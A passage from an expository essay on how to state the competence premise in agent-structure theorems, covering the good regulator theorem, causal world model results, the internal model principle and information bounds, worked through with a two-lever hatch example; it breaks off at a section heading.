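# Stating "robustly achieves goals" precisely: the competence premise in theorems about agent structure

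## What a competence premise is and what it must do

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Thermostats, chess programs and people are all agents in this sense. One can describe an agent by its behavior, meaning what it does and how often this leads to the result someone wants, or by its structure, meaning the parts inside it and how they work together. Systems with the same behavior can have different structures. For example, quicksort and insertion sort put a list into the same order using different steps, so someone who sees only the sorted list can't tell which program ran.

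Agent-structure statements are conjectures and theorems that the behavior of systems good at achieving goals reveals their internal structure. Each is a conditional: if a system reliably achieves goals across many environments, then it must contain some structure, such as a model of the world, a planner, or at least a memory for certain facts. The "if" part, which is the assumption about how well the system performs, is called the *competence premise*, and the "then" part is called the *structural conclusion*. A *selection theorem* is a proved result that anything passing a given performance test must have a given property.

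The premise that a system "achieves goals reliably" leaves open which environments count, whether the system must handle one goal or many, and how well it must perform compared with what standard. Each answer changes what the theorem implies, and some make the theorem trivial.

### From a question to a loose formalism

In a 2019 post, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. According to *Agent structure problem*, a summary by the agent foundations group Dovetail, the idea became popular when John Wentworth described a version of it. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) starts from a formulation by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof. The premise is that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world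 into a small portion of their possible states. The desired conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system's size or optimization power grows.

Wentworth added the word "robustly" after the post first appeared, when a reader pointed out that it was missing. In the comments, readers tested the premise on a black hole, a virus that leaves a whole population coughing, and a computer that waits 24 hours and then runs a prewritten attack on other machines. Nobody would call these planners. One reply was that the attack works only until someone patches the flaw it exploits, whereas a system with a model and a planner would look for another flaw. That seems right, but the premise then depends entirely on "robustly", which the post does not define.

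Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, wrote the question out far enough to show where the definitions have to go. The setting has two halves, a policy and an environment, which take turns. The policy receives an observation, updates its memory and puts out an action. The environment receives the action, updates its own state and puts out the next observation. Altair calls the acting half a policy because whether it deserves the name "agent" is the very thing in question. (Most later papers call anything that follows a policy an agent.)

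The environment half comes from an *environment class*, the set of possible worlds in which the premise requires good performance. Altair wants this class to be diverse, and gives mazes without loops as an example of a class that is too narrow. A policy that follows the left-hand wall solves every such maze, yet it has no interesting agent structure.

The next component is a performance measure, which gives a policy a single number based on the sequences of environment states that occur when it runs in every environment of the class up to some time *T*. The number depends on these states and not on what the policy observes, so a policy cannot score well merely by receiving pleasant observations. Altair's most natural candidate is expected utility, which needs a utility function over states and a probability for each environment, though a ranking of states might be enough.

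Altair then uses the measure to exclude every policy whose performance falls more than some *ε* short of ideal. A giant table of responses could pass this test, so Altair also excludes policies whose description is longer than some limit *L*.

What remains is to ask how agent-like the survivors are. Let *g*(π) be the degree of agent structure of a policy π, with 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a look-up table. The hoped-for result is a function *f* such that every surviving policy satisfies

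*g*(π) ≥ *f*(*T*, *ε*, *L*),

with *f* approaching 1 as the running time grows and the performance gap and the length limit shrink. In words: tell me how long your system ran, how well it did and how big it is, and I can tell you the least amount of agent structure it must have. The constant function *f* = 0 satisfies the inequality and is worthless, so all the content lies in how far above zero one can push *f*.

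Altair says this is not a theorem, and not yet even a conjecture, because the central objects have types but no definitions. Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof, for reasons given in Dovetail's summary. If the claim is mostly true, measuring a system's performance, which developers do anyway, puts a lower bound on how agentic the system is. If it is false, there can be systems that work reliably across many environments without being agents inside, and such systems may be less dangerous. Wentworth adds that a disproof is harder to get, because it has to cover every framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a proof can use any one of them.

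### The lever example

A small example makes the definitions concrete. An agent can see whether a hatch is Ready, Open or Jammed, and can pull one of two levers. When the hatch is Ready, lever A opens it with probability *p* and lever B opens it with probability *q*. If the pull fails, the hatch jams. When the hatch is Open or Jammed, pulling either lever returns it to Ready.

| Present state | Pull lever A | Pull lever B |
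|---|---|---|
| Ready | Open with probability *p*, otherwise Jammed | Open with probability *q*, otherwise Jammed |
| Open | Ready | Ready |
| Jammed | Ready | Ready |

This is a *controlled Markov process*: a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action, with no reward specified. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies such processes and makes the standard assumptions that they are finite, stationary (the probabilities do not change over time) and communicating (every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions). The lever world is communicating as long as at least one lever can open the hatch and at least one can jam it.

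A *policy* is a rule that takes what the agent has observed so far and returns the next action, or probabilities over actions. "Always pull A" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes a goal as input, so the same agent can be given many goals. The simplest goals concern the next state, such as "Open next". Longer goals combine sub-goals, and the *goal depth* is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. "Open, then Ready, then Open again, each at the next step" has depth three.

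Now let *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4. For the goal "Open next", starting from Ready, the best policy pulls A and succeeds with probability 0.8. Tossing a coin succeeds with probability 0.6, and pulling B with probability 0.4. The *normalized regret*, written δ, is the fraction of the best achievable success probability that the agent loses:

δ = 1 − (agent's success probability) / (best achievable success probability).

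Pulling A has a regret of 0, flipping the coin 0.25, and pulling B 0.5. A *success threshold*, by contrast, is a fixed level, such as "succeeds at least 70% of the time", that doesn't depend on how well the best possible agent could do.

When there is more than one goal or environment, the premise must include a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the policy "always pull A" is given a second goal, "Jammed next". It succeeds with probability 0.2, while pulling B would succeed with probability 0.6, so its regret on this goal is 2/3. A *worst-case criterion* requires the bound to hold in every environment and for every goal in the class, so the policy's score is 2/3. An *average-case criterion* requires the bound to hold only on average over a stated distribution, so the score is 1/3 if the two goals are equally likely.

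Competence premises also differ in what the agent knows at the start. *Fixed-policy competence* is good performance by an agent already fitted to its environment, or told which one it is in. *Learning competence* is good performance by an agent that must find out which environment it is in from its own experience, with losses during learning counted. An agent fitted to the hatch above pulls A from the start, while one that does not know which lever is better has to try them and will jam the hatch a few times as it learns.

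### How much a conclusion can assert

Structural conclusions differ a good deal in strength, and papers that advertise "world models" do not all mean the same thing.

The weakest kind concerns *recoverable information*. Someone who has only the policy, and can query it with different goals, can work out facts about the environment. In the lever world, if an agent known to be optimal for "Open next" pulls A, then *p* is at least as large as *q*. Richens and colleagues showed that competence at sufficiently deep goals reveals approximate values for all the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that randomize and do not see the full state. These results concern the policy as a rule from inputs to outputs. Richens and colleagues note that they prove that the policy encodes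 a model, not that the agent uses it for anything, such as planning.

A stronger kind of conclusion concerns *necessary memory*, meaning that the agent's internal state must differ between certain pasts. Suppose a sign, visible only at the start, shows whether someone has swapped the two levers. If they are swapped, A opens the hatch with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.8. Later the hatch is Ready and the sign is gone. An agent that has forgotten the sign must treat both cases alike. If it pulls A with probability *x*, its regret is 0.5(1 − *x*) with the levers in their usual places and 0.5*x* with the levers swapped. The average over the two cases is 0.25 for every *x*, so any agent with a lower average regret must have kept some information from the sign.

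Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a general version of this using bets. After some history the agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions, and it succeeds if the bet is right. Take pairs of histories that look the same at the last step but call for opposite bets, with the event's probability at least γ above one half after one history and at least γ below it after the other. If the agent's memory merges such pairs, its average regret is at least

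(share of cases merged in this way) × *c*(γ)/2, where *c*(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

For a bet on whether lever A will open the hatch, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, so γ is 0.1 and the bound for an agent that always forgets the sign is 1/6. Always betting on Open attains this bound exactly, losing nothing when the levers are in their usual places and a third of the achievable success when someone has swapped them. The conclusion identifies distinctions that the agent's memory must preserve, but not how the agent stores them or computes with them.

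The strongest kind of conclusion, and the one Wentworth wants, is that the agent has a *working internal model*, which it consults to choose. Wentworth defines a search process as a subsystem that takes in a problem from a fairly broad range, returns a plan, and exchanges nothing else with the rest of the system. The world model should be a similarly separate part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Wentworth gives "no credit" for showing only that the agent behaves equivalently to a system with these parts.

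A commenter on Wentworth's post described an obstacle to getting from necessary memory to a working model. One agent might build a world model by gradient descent (repeated small improvements) and then find a plan by gradient descent on that model. Another program could start with an arbitrary plan and repeatedly sample world models, score each by how well it fits the evidence, and nudge the plan in the direction that would improve it under each model, weighted by that model's score. The commenter argued that this program should arrive at the same plan without ever storing a best model of the world. It will in general need more computation, and the commenter thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version must separate modeling from planning. If the construction works, a premise about success alone cannot imply that the agent has a working model as a separate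 part. The premise would also have to restrict resources.

### A premise that lets everything through

The best-known attempt to prove a statement of this kind is also the best illustration of a failed premise. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system whose state *S* varies at random, a regulator that responds with *R*, and an outcome *Z* that *S* and *R* together determine. In a heated room, *S* might be the weather, *R* the setting of the heater and *Z* the room temperature. They counted regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome,

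*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *P*(*z*) log *P*(*z*),

is as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and it is zero when one outcome is certain.

The proof is short. Suppose that for some state *s* the regulator sometimes responds in a way that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes in a way that leads to *z*₂. Shifting probability from the response leading to the less likely outcome to the response leading to the more likely one makes the distribution of outcomes more lopsided. This lowers the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state of the system. It may still choose at random among responses that give the same outcome, but removing this randomness doesn't change the outcomes, and it leaves a regulator whose response is a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby called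 this function a mapping from *S* to *R*, and because of it they called the regulator a model of the system.

But a function may be constant. If one setting of the heater produces the same temperature in all weather, then a heater stuck at that setting has minimal outcome entropy and no unnecessary randomness, so it passes the test. Its "model" of the weather is a constant, which contains no information about the weather. Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* concludes that the result is a neat theorem about random variables and entropy but not usefully a theorem about models. Richens and colleagues make the same complaint about constant policies.

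Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, points to another weakness. The proof gives the regulator the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copies its input to its output would also count as a model.

The choice of score makes the problem worse, because outcomes can have low entropy and still be bad. Harwood relays the example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350°F with near certainty. In the lever world with *p* = 0.8, pulling A gives an outcome entropy of about 0.72 bits. If lever B were nearly useless, with *q* = 0.1, pulling B would give about 0.47 bits. A regulator chosen for low entropy would therefore pull B and jam the hatch nine times out of ten.

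One response is to keep the slogan and change what "model" means. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, count a system as a good regulator if, from suitable starting states, it and its environment stay within a chosen set of good states forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The theorem holds even for a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief an observer attributes to it ("the world is in one of the acceptable states") never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model may be trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with every clue. I think this is the honest way to keep the slogan, but the interesting question is then which performance tests a detective passes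 and a doorstop fails.

Wentworth's repair changes the premise. The regulator receives information in two rounds and must decide after the first what to remember. The second round determines which "game" it has to play, meaning how its action and the system's state affect the outcome. If the possible games are rich enough that any two different states of knowledge require different play in at least one game, then an optimal regulator that stores no more than it needs must store the equivalent of the full probability distribution over the system's state, given what it saw in the first round. A regulator that always gives the same response no longer satisfies the premise. The new premise is much more demanding, since it requires exact optimality, many games and a memory of minimal size, and the conclusion is about what the memory contains, not about search.

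### Four tests of a premise

These examples suggest four things to check before relying on a competence premise.

*Some agent can satisfy it.* If no policy meets the premise, the theorem is true but useless. For example, if the better lever opens the hatch 80% of the time, no policy can satisfy "opens the hatch at least 90% of the time." Altair ran into a subtler form of the problem. In a fixed number of steps, a policy can take only finitely many sequences of actions, so only finitely many scores are possible. If the required score keeps rising, eventually no policy can reach it. This is why the formalism uses the gap from ideal performance. The limit on length must also allow at least one real agent.

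*Trivial policies must not satisfy the premise.* The stuck heater, the doorstop and the wall-follower are the first policies to test. In the lever world, "always pull A" has zero regret for "Open next", so a premise with only that goal is too weak to support any interesting claim about the agent's internals. Adding the goal "Jammed next" is enough to rule this policy out. Nayebi's premise excludes such policies by requiring that each of the two possible bets be clearly correct in a nontrivial share of cases, so an agent that always bets the same way incurs regret.

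*It is strong enough for the conclusion.* A premise can rule out trivial policies and still be too weak. The policy "pull A when the goal is Open, pull B when the goal is Jammed" is not constant and has zero regret on both goals. But it would be just as good if *p* were 0.51 and *q* were 0.50, so it shows which lever is better but not how good either one is. Zero regret on these two goals is therefore enough to conclude that the agent's behavior reflects the ranking of the levers, but not that one can recover *p* and *q*. More generally, Richens and colleagues proved that one can derive only trivial bounds on the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal for every goal about the immediate next state.

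*Someone can check it.* A theorem about competent agents can be applied to an actual system only if there is some way to find out whether the system is competent in the required sense. Normalized regret depends on the best achievable success probability, which is easy to compute for a hatch with known levers and hard for almost anything else. There may also be too many goals to test. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth *n* in the framework of Richens and colleagues grows doubly exponentially in *n*, so nobody could test an agent on all of them even at modest depths. However, Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only a small subset, consisting of *n* composite goals. A premise limited to goals of that sort assumes less about the agent, supports the same conclusion, and covers few enough goals to test them all.

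## Choosing the environments the agent must handle

A competence premise can require success in one environment, in one environment plus altered versions of it, or in a wide class whose members have little in common. In the lever world, the single environment is the hatch with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4. Swapping the levers gives an altered version. A wide class might contain the hatch with every pair of values for *p* and *q*, or even every computable environment, which *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* lists as one option.

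The choice matters because a policy can have facts about its environment built in as fixed habits. With one environment and one goal, every relevant fact can be built in, and the result is "always pull A". In a class of environments, a habit is safe only if the fact behind it holds in every member. To judge a class, one should therefore look for facts that all its members share and ask whether a policy could get by on those alone. (A single environment is not always too narrow. The 2025 theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues uses only one, and gets its variety from the goals.)

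### A large class that is still too narrow

Altair's mazes without loops form an infinite class, and two of them may have no turns in common. The wall-follower can solve all of them because each is a tree of corridors. Someone who keeps a hand on the left wall therefore walks along every corridor once in each direction and must come to the exit.

Adding mazes with loops rules out this policy. For example, if a corridor runs around a square block and the exit is inside the block, through a door in the corridor's inner wall, a walker who keeps a hand on the outer wall will circle forever.

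Even in the larger class, a trivial policy succeeds if the score is only whether the walker ever arrives. A walker who turns at random at every junction eventually reaches the exit of any finite maze with probability 1, with or without loops. To exclude random wandering, the premise needs a time limit or a penalty for each step. Whether an environment class is diverse enough therefore depends on how the premise defines success.

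### Finite, stationary and communicating environments

Random wandering works because the maze has finitely many places, its walls don't move, and it contains no traps. These properties correspond to the standard conditions that a controlled Markov process be finite, stationary and communicating. Each condition makes a proof easier and excludes some real settings.

A finite environment keeps the list of facts to recover short. The lever world has three states and two actions, so a complete model has six rows of probabilities. A robot arm whose joints can take any angle has infinitely many states, so a theorem about finite processes applies to it only after someone rounds the angles.

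Assuming stationarity lets us apply evidence from one time to another, but it excludes machines that wear out and opponents who learn. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a May 2025 workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, gives the example of a farm's irrigation system. In the dry season, turning it on makes the soil wetter. In the rainy season the soil is already saturated, so two consecutive rainy days would suggest that irrigation is unrelated to soil moisture. One remedy the paper discusses is to add the time to the state, so that the rule for moving between states no longer changes. The agent must then also perform well when someone intervenes on the time, which makes the premise more demanding. If the time never repeats, the other two conditions also fail, because there are infinitely many states and the agent can't return to earlier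 ones.

The communicating condition makes trials repeatable. In the lever world the hatch always returns to Ready, so we can give the agent a goal such as "at least 70 openings in 100 tries". If a jam were permanent, the first failure would end the test, and even with the better lever the chance of reaching a tenth try would be only 0.8⁹, or about 13%. The condition also ensures that the agent can reach every part of the environment. If part of it lies behind a door that no policy can open, good and bad policies do equally well on goals there, and we can't infer from success what the agent knows about that part. But the condition excludes everything irreversible, such as deaths, broken vases, spent fuel and captured chess pieces.

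### Perturbing one environment

An experimenter can also put an agent into many different situations by changing its environment. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) starts from a single environment and requires the agent to perform well after every change of a certain kind. It concludes that an agent able to adapt to all these changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

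They describe the environment as a *causal Bayesian network*. A Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows between them that never form a cycle, and the probability of each variable given its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any combination of values:

*P*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = ∏ *P*(*v*ᵢ | parents of *v*ᵢ).

The network is causal if we can also use its arrows to predict what happens when someone sets a variable by hand. To do so, we drop that variable's own factor from the product and leave the others unchanged.

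The lever world takes this form if another person pulls the levers and the agent bets on the result. *L* is the lever the person pulls, and *H* is the hatch, which ends up Open or Jammed. An arrow runs from *L* to *H*, and the hatch opens with the usual probability of 0.8 for lever A and 0.4 for lever B. Suppose the person pulls A 70% of the time. The agent sees neither variable, bets on Open or Jammed, and receives a utility of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Finding the hatch open would raise the probability that the person pulled A from 0.7 to about 0.82, while forcing it open with a crowbar would leave that probability at 0.7. The network gives the correct probability in both cases.

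A *local intervention* changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. The rule can set the value ("the hatch is now Jammed"), shift it, or exchange two values ("whichever lever the person chooses, the other one moves"). A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities. More general interventions could give a variable new parents, and whether a new arrow creates a cycle depends on the arrows already there. Richens and Everitt avoid these interventions because allowing them would assume knowledge of the graph, which the theorem is supposed to derive.

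Allowing mixtures of local interventions makes the set of changes very large. No single local intervention can turn a coin that always lands heads into a fair one, because its rule must send every "heads" to the same value. A mixture of "set to heads" and "set to tails" can, and mixtures can give the environment's variables any joint distribution. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* notes that an agent that handles every intervention becomes less realistic as the set of interventions grows.

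Richens and Everitt also let the experimenter hide some of the agent's observations, which they count as a local intervention. The *Illustrated Summary* disputes that classification, I think correctly. Hiding an input removes an arrow into the decision, whereas fixing the input's value would also affect everything else that depends on it.

### The two assumptions and the first theorem

Their first assumption is that the decision does not influence any variable in the environment that in turn influences the utility. The bet satisfies this because betting on the hatch doesn't move the hatch. Most prediction and classification tasks also satisfy it. Most control tasks do not, and neither does the original lever world, where the agent itself pulls the lever.

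The second assumption, *domain dependence*, is that no single policy is best under every distribution of the variables. This rules out tasks that a stuck heater could do perfectly and tasks in which the agent sees everything that matters. If the agent could look at the hatch before betting, it would bet on what it saw under every intervention, and its policy would carry no information about the levers.

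By Theorem 1, for almost all environments and utility functions that satisfy both assumptions, the agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the graph and the joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility. Reconstructing the model requires already knowing the utility function and the list of variables. The theorem does not cover variables that are not upstream of the utility, such as the color of the hatch.

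Here, "for almost all" means that the exceptions to the theorem have zero volume in the space of parameters, where each point specifies the probabilities in the network and the values of the utility function. Parameters drawn from a smooth distribution would be an exception with probability zero. The exceptions have zero volume because the proof requires certain polynomials in the parameters to be nonzero, and a polynomial that is not identically zero is zero only on a set with zero volume.

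The betting example has an exception when *p* = *q*. The choice of lever then makes no difference to the hatch, so nobody can work out from the agent's bets how often the person pulls A. This equality is unlikely if the parameters are drawn at random, but not if an engineer chooses them. A buyer may well order two identical levers, and backup systems are designed so that the failure of one part makes no difference.

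### Finding the point where the agent changes its mind

The main step of the proof is to mix two interventions under which the agent makes different decisions and look for the mixture at which the agent's preference switches.

If the experimenter sets *L* to A, the agent bets on Open. If the experimenter sets *H* to Jammed, it bets on Jammed. Now mix the two, using the first intervention with probability *m* and the second with probability 1 − *m*. The agent knows *m* but not which of the two happened. Its expected utilities are

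Open: 0.8*m*  Jammed: 0.2*m* + (1 − *m*) = 1 − 0.8*m*.

These are equal at *m* = 0.625. Above this value the agent bets on Open, and below it on Jammed. An observer who doesn't know *p* can work it out from the switching point *m*\*, where *pm*\* = 1 − *pm*\*, so *p* = 1/(2*m*\*) = 0.8. To find *m*\*, Richens and Everitt draw *m* uniformly at random many times. The share of draws on which the agent bets on Jammed estimates *m*\*.

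The same method works for lever B. The agent starts out betting on Jammed, so the observer mixes in the intervention that sets the hatch to Open. The agent switches its bet at 5/6, which gives a probability of jamming of 0.6 and hence *q* = 0.4. Since *p* and *q* differ, there must be an arrow from the lever to the hatch.

The observer can then go one step upstream by leaving the lever to the other person and mixing this case with "set *H* to Jammed". The agent now switches at about 0.735, so the hatch opens 68% of the time when nobody interferes. If *a* is the fraction of the time the person pulls A, then 0.8*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*) = 0.68, and *a* = 0.7. The observer has learned this from the agent's bets on the hatch alone, even though the agent can see neither the person nor the lever. The general proof works the same way, starting with the variables that affect the utility directly and moving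 upstream, with one unknown at each step.

### Agents that are not quite optimal

Theorem 2 lets the agent's expected utility fall short of the optimum by up to *r* under every intervention. This regret is an absolute loss, not the fraction δ. The observer can still recover an approximate model, and for small *r* the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to *r*.

Suppose *r* = 0.08 and the agent switches at 0.625 as before. It may have switched slightly too early or too late, so the observer can conclude only that *p* lies between (1 − *r*)/(2*m*\*) and (1 + *r*)/(2*m*\*), or about 0.74 and 0.86. This is accurate enough to tell lever A from a lever that works 40% of the time. But suppose lever B worked 75% of the time and the agent switched at 2/3. The interval for *q*, 0.69 to 0.81, would overlap with the one for *p*, so the observer could not tell whether the choice of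 lever matters and would leave the arrow out. In general, the recovered graph contains no false arrows but may lack weak ones. The "almost all" clause is also less reassuring here, because near-coincidences have positive probability, unlike exact ones.

A third theorem gives the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies, again with errors that grow in proportion. Together, the theorems mean that handling these interventions is as hard as learning the causal model. An agent trained only on records of which lever the person pulled and what the hatch did cannot, without further assumptions, tell whether the lever affects the hatch or the hatch affects the choice of lever, so it cannot know how to bet under every intervention. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of transferring to new settings.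 Whether any agent can satisfy the premise may therefore depend on the data available for training.

Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a binary decision, a random utility function, and two hidden binary variables, *X* and *Y*, with random probabilities and an arrow between them pointing one way or the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret bound, and otherwise chose the better one. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention, the method still found the arrow's direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors seemed to grow less than proportionally with the bound.

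This is encouraging evidence that the method tolerates mistakes, but the networks were tiny, and the agents computed their decisions from the true model with some added randomness. The simulation therefore does not show that an agent trained in the ordinary way would satisfy the premise.

The conclusion is also of the weakest kind, because it establishes only that information is recoverable. The *Illustrated Summary* adds that calling the recovered model the agent's own world model is misleading, because the observer chooses its variables and a different choice would produce a different model. A separate objection is that the premise assumes the agent is told which intervention has occurred.

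### What a smaller set of interventions reveals

Requiring the agent to handle all mixtures of local interventions on all variables is a strong assumption. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. In the betting example, we can work out how much an optimal agent would reveal.

| Interventions the agent must handle | What its bets reveal |
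|---|---|
| None | The hatch opens at least half the time |
| Setting the lever | *p* is at least 0.5 and *q* is at most 0.5 |
| Setting the lever, with mixtures | Also, *p* is three times as far from 0.5 as *q* is |
| Setting the lever or the hatch, with mixtures | *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4 |

In the second row, the observer learns that the lever matters, but only by luck. If *q* were 0.55, the agent would bet on Open in both cases and the lever would look irrelevant. In the third row, the agent is indifferent when the mixture sets the lever to A a quarter of the time. It would also be indifferent at that point if *p* were 0.65 and *q* were 0.45, so the observer can recover a ratio but not the values of *p* and *q*.

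Setting the hatch directly gives the observer an outcome of known probability to compare against. Without it, the observer can only compare one unknown probability with another. A premise with a few well-chosen interventions may therefore support stronger conclusions than a premise with many that all act on the same variable.

### Decisions that change the environment

Richens and Everitt expected that their first assumption could be dropped, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the result without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. "Mediation" means that the agent's actions affect the environment and, through it, the utility. In an example from this workshop paper, a sprinkler controller gains utility when the grass is wet and loses some whenever it uses water. The month affects the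 chance of rain, and both the rain and the sprinkler can make the grass wet.

The algorithm in the workshop paper still uses switching points, but it needs nine assumptions. The agent must be exactly optimal under all mixtures of local interventions. More importantly, the observer must already know which variables the decision affects directly, and with what probabilities. If the agent makes a single pull in the lever world, its decision directly affects the hatch, so the observer would have to know *p* and *q* from the start, leaving nothing to recover.

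The requirement is milder for tasks with many steps, because the observer must know in advance only the effects a decision has within the same time step. The method treats the agent's previous action as another chance variable and can recover its effects on the next state. In the lever world, the agent's own last pull would replace the other person's pull in the betting example. The extension therefore covers agents that act on the world, as long as the effects they have to understand occur a step later.

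Ceriscioli and Mohan calculate that the worst-case running time of their algorithm for reconstructing the causal model grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a large environment, the theorem would then imply that the agent's policy contains a causal model without giving anyone a practical way to extract it.

### Regulators that must survive changes in the plant

Control engineers were using perturbations in a competence premise half a century ago. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) considered a controller that must keep a linear system's output on target despite outside disturbances, and must still do so after small changes, of specified types, in the system's parameters. They proved the *internal model principle*, which says that such a controller must receive feedback about the output it regulates, and that the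 feedback loop must contain a model of the process that generates the outside signals.

For example, suppose cold weather draws heat out of a room at a constant rate. A heater stuck at exactly the right setting would pass a test in that one room, but if it weakened a little, the room would get too cold and the heater would fail. A better controller raises the power while the room is too cold, lowers it while the room is too warm, and otherwise holds it steady. This brings the temperature back to the target after any small change in the heater's strength.

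Once the room is at the target temperature, the error is zero, but the controller must keep supplying heat. It therefore needs a part that can produce a constant signal without an error driving it, and this part is its model of the constant disturbance. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) notes that such a model can generate any constant signal and needs no calibration. If the disturbance rose and fell with the time of day, the controller would need an internal oscillator with the same period.

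Wonham (2018) restates the principle as two assertions about a very general class of systems, linear or not. The first is that a controller that works from the error needs an internal model to regulate perfectly. The second is that perfect regulation that survives perturbations requires both error feedback and an internal model. The second assertion derives error feedback from the demand for robustness instead of assuming it. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) shows that when a system that runs without outside input has an internal model in this sense, one can also interpret it as performing Bayesian filtering, or updating beliefs about a hidden state as observations arrive.

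The internal model principle and the theorems of Richens and Everitt both consider perturbations of a single environment, but they imply models of different things. The temperature controller is the same for every strength of the heater, so it can't rely on the exact strength. It must model the disturbance, whose form stays the same across all the perturbations. The betting agent may change its policy for each intervention, and to do so correctly it must know how the variables respond. The internal model principle also gives a stronger kind of conclusion, since the model is a working part of the feedback loop and not just something an observer could reconstruct. That part may be very simple, though, since for a constant disturbance it only has to store one number.

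## Choosing one goal or many

The goal stays fixed in the theorems about changed environments. The betting agent always tries to be right about the hatch, and the temperature controller always has the same target. A premise can instead require success at many goals in one environment. Starting with an agent that has only one goal makes it easiest to see what the extra goals contribute.

Suppose we know that lever B opens the hatch half the time, so *q* = 0.5, but we don't know *p*. We also know that an agent follows an optimal policy for keeping the hatch open as often as possible. If it pulls A when the hatch is Ready, then *p* is at least 0.5, and if it pulls B, *p* is at most 0.5. We can learn nothing else about *p* from its behavior, because the best policy is the same for *p* = 0.51 as for *p* = 0.99.

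### How much one goal reveals

If every value of *p* between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the agent's choice of lever answers a question with two equally likely answers. This is one *bit* of information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated the corresponding amount for a large class of goals. Their agent receives a reward that depends only on the current state and is not the same in every state. It maximizes the total over a fixed number of steps, a total that counts later rewards for less, or the long-run average. In an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, an optimal policy carries exactly

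*n* log *m* bits

of information about the environment, with the logarithm taken to base 2. For three states and two levers, that is 3 bits.

Harwood and colleagues prove this by counting policies. They consider only policies that use no memory and do not randomize, so with three states and two levers there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. If the effects of the two levers are swapped in one state, the optimal policy stays the same except that it chooses the other lever in that state. Since the swap turns any set of environments into an equally large set, each of the 8 policies must be optimal in an eighth of all possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore rules out seven eighths of the possibilities, which gives log 8 = 3 bits of information. In general, *n* states and *m* levers allow *m*ⁿ policies, so learning the optimal one gives log *m*ⁿ = *n* log *m* bits.

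This argument relies on a *uniform prior*, which treats every table of transition probabilities as equally likely before we see the policy. It also requires ties between policies to have probability zero. This holds under the uniform prior because two actions are as unlikely to have exactly the same value as two randomly drawn numbers are to agree in every decimal place.

The lever world is one of these exceptions. When the hatch is Open or Jammed, both levers return it to Ready, so the agent's choice there makes no difference and four policies are optimal. If we know we are in a lever world and consider all pairs of *p* and *q* equally likely, we learn only which lever is better from an optimal policy, which is 1 bit rather than 3. Harwood and colleagues extend their result to any prior density that stays the same when the actions are relabeled, but the extension doesn't cover lever worlds,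 because they all have ties. Real environments also contain many choices that make no difference, so the uniform prior probably overstates how much a typical policy reveals.

This figure can't understate the information, though, because Harwood and colleagues also show that an optimal policy carries at most *n* log *m* on average under any other prior. If we knew that *q* = 0.1, for instance, we would already expect the agent to pull A, so seeing it do so would tell us little. On average we would learn about 0.47 bits.

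This upper limit is small compared with the information in a complete model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 free real-valued transition probabilities, while an optimal policy for one reward carries about 46 bits. An agent can therefore pursue a single goal optimally and still reveal very little about its world. This result is useful for finding a premise that ordinary agents can meet, because it gives the exact size of a partial model, whereas other theorems require a nearly complete one. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information remains when the policy is only close to optimal.

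Adding goals of the same kind doesn't always help. In the lever world, Open and Jammed are both followed by Ready, so the best lever depends only on whether Open or Jammed has the higher reward. Even an agent that is optimal for every possible reward on the three states reveals only which lever is better. Goals with different penalties for pulling lever A would reveal more, because an agent maximizing its average reward would keep pulling A until the penalty exceeded (*p* − *q*) times the extra reward for Open. More goals help when they make the agent weigh the same probability against different amounts, which even a long list of goals may fail to do.

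### Goals as sequences and alternatives

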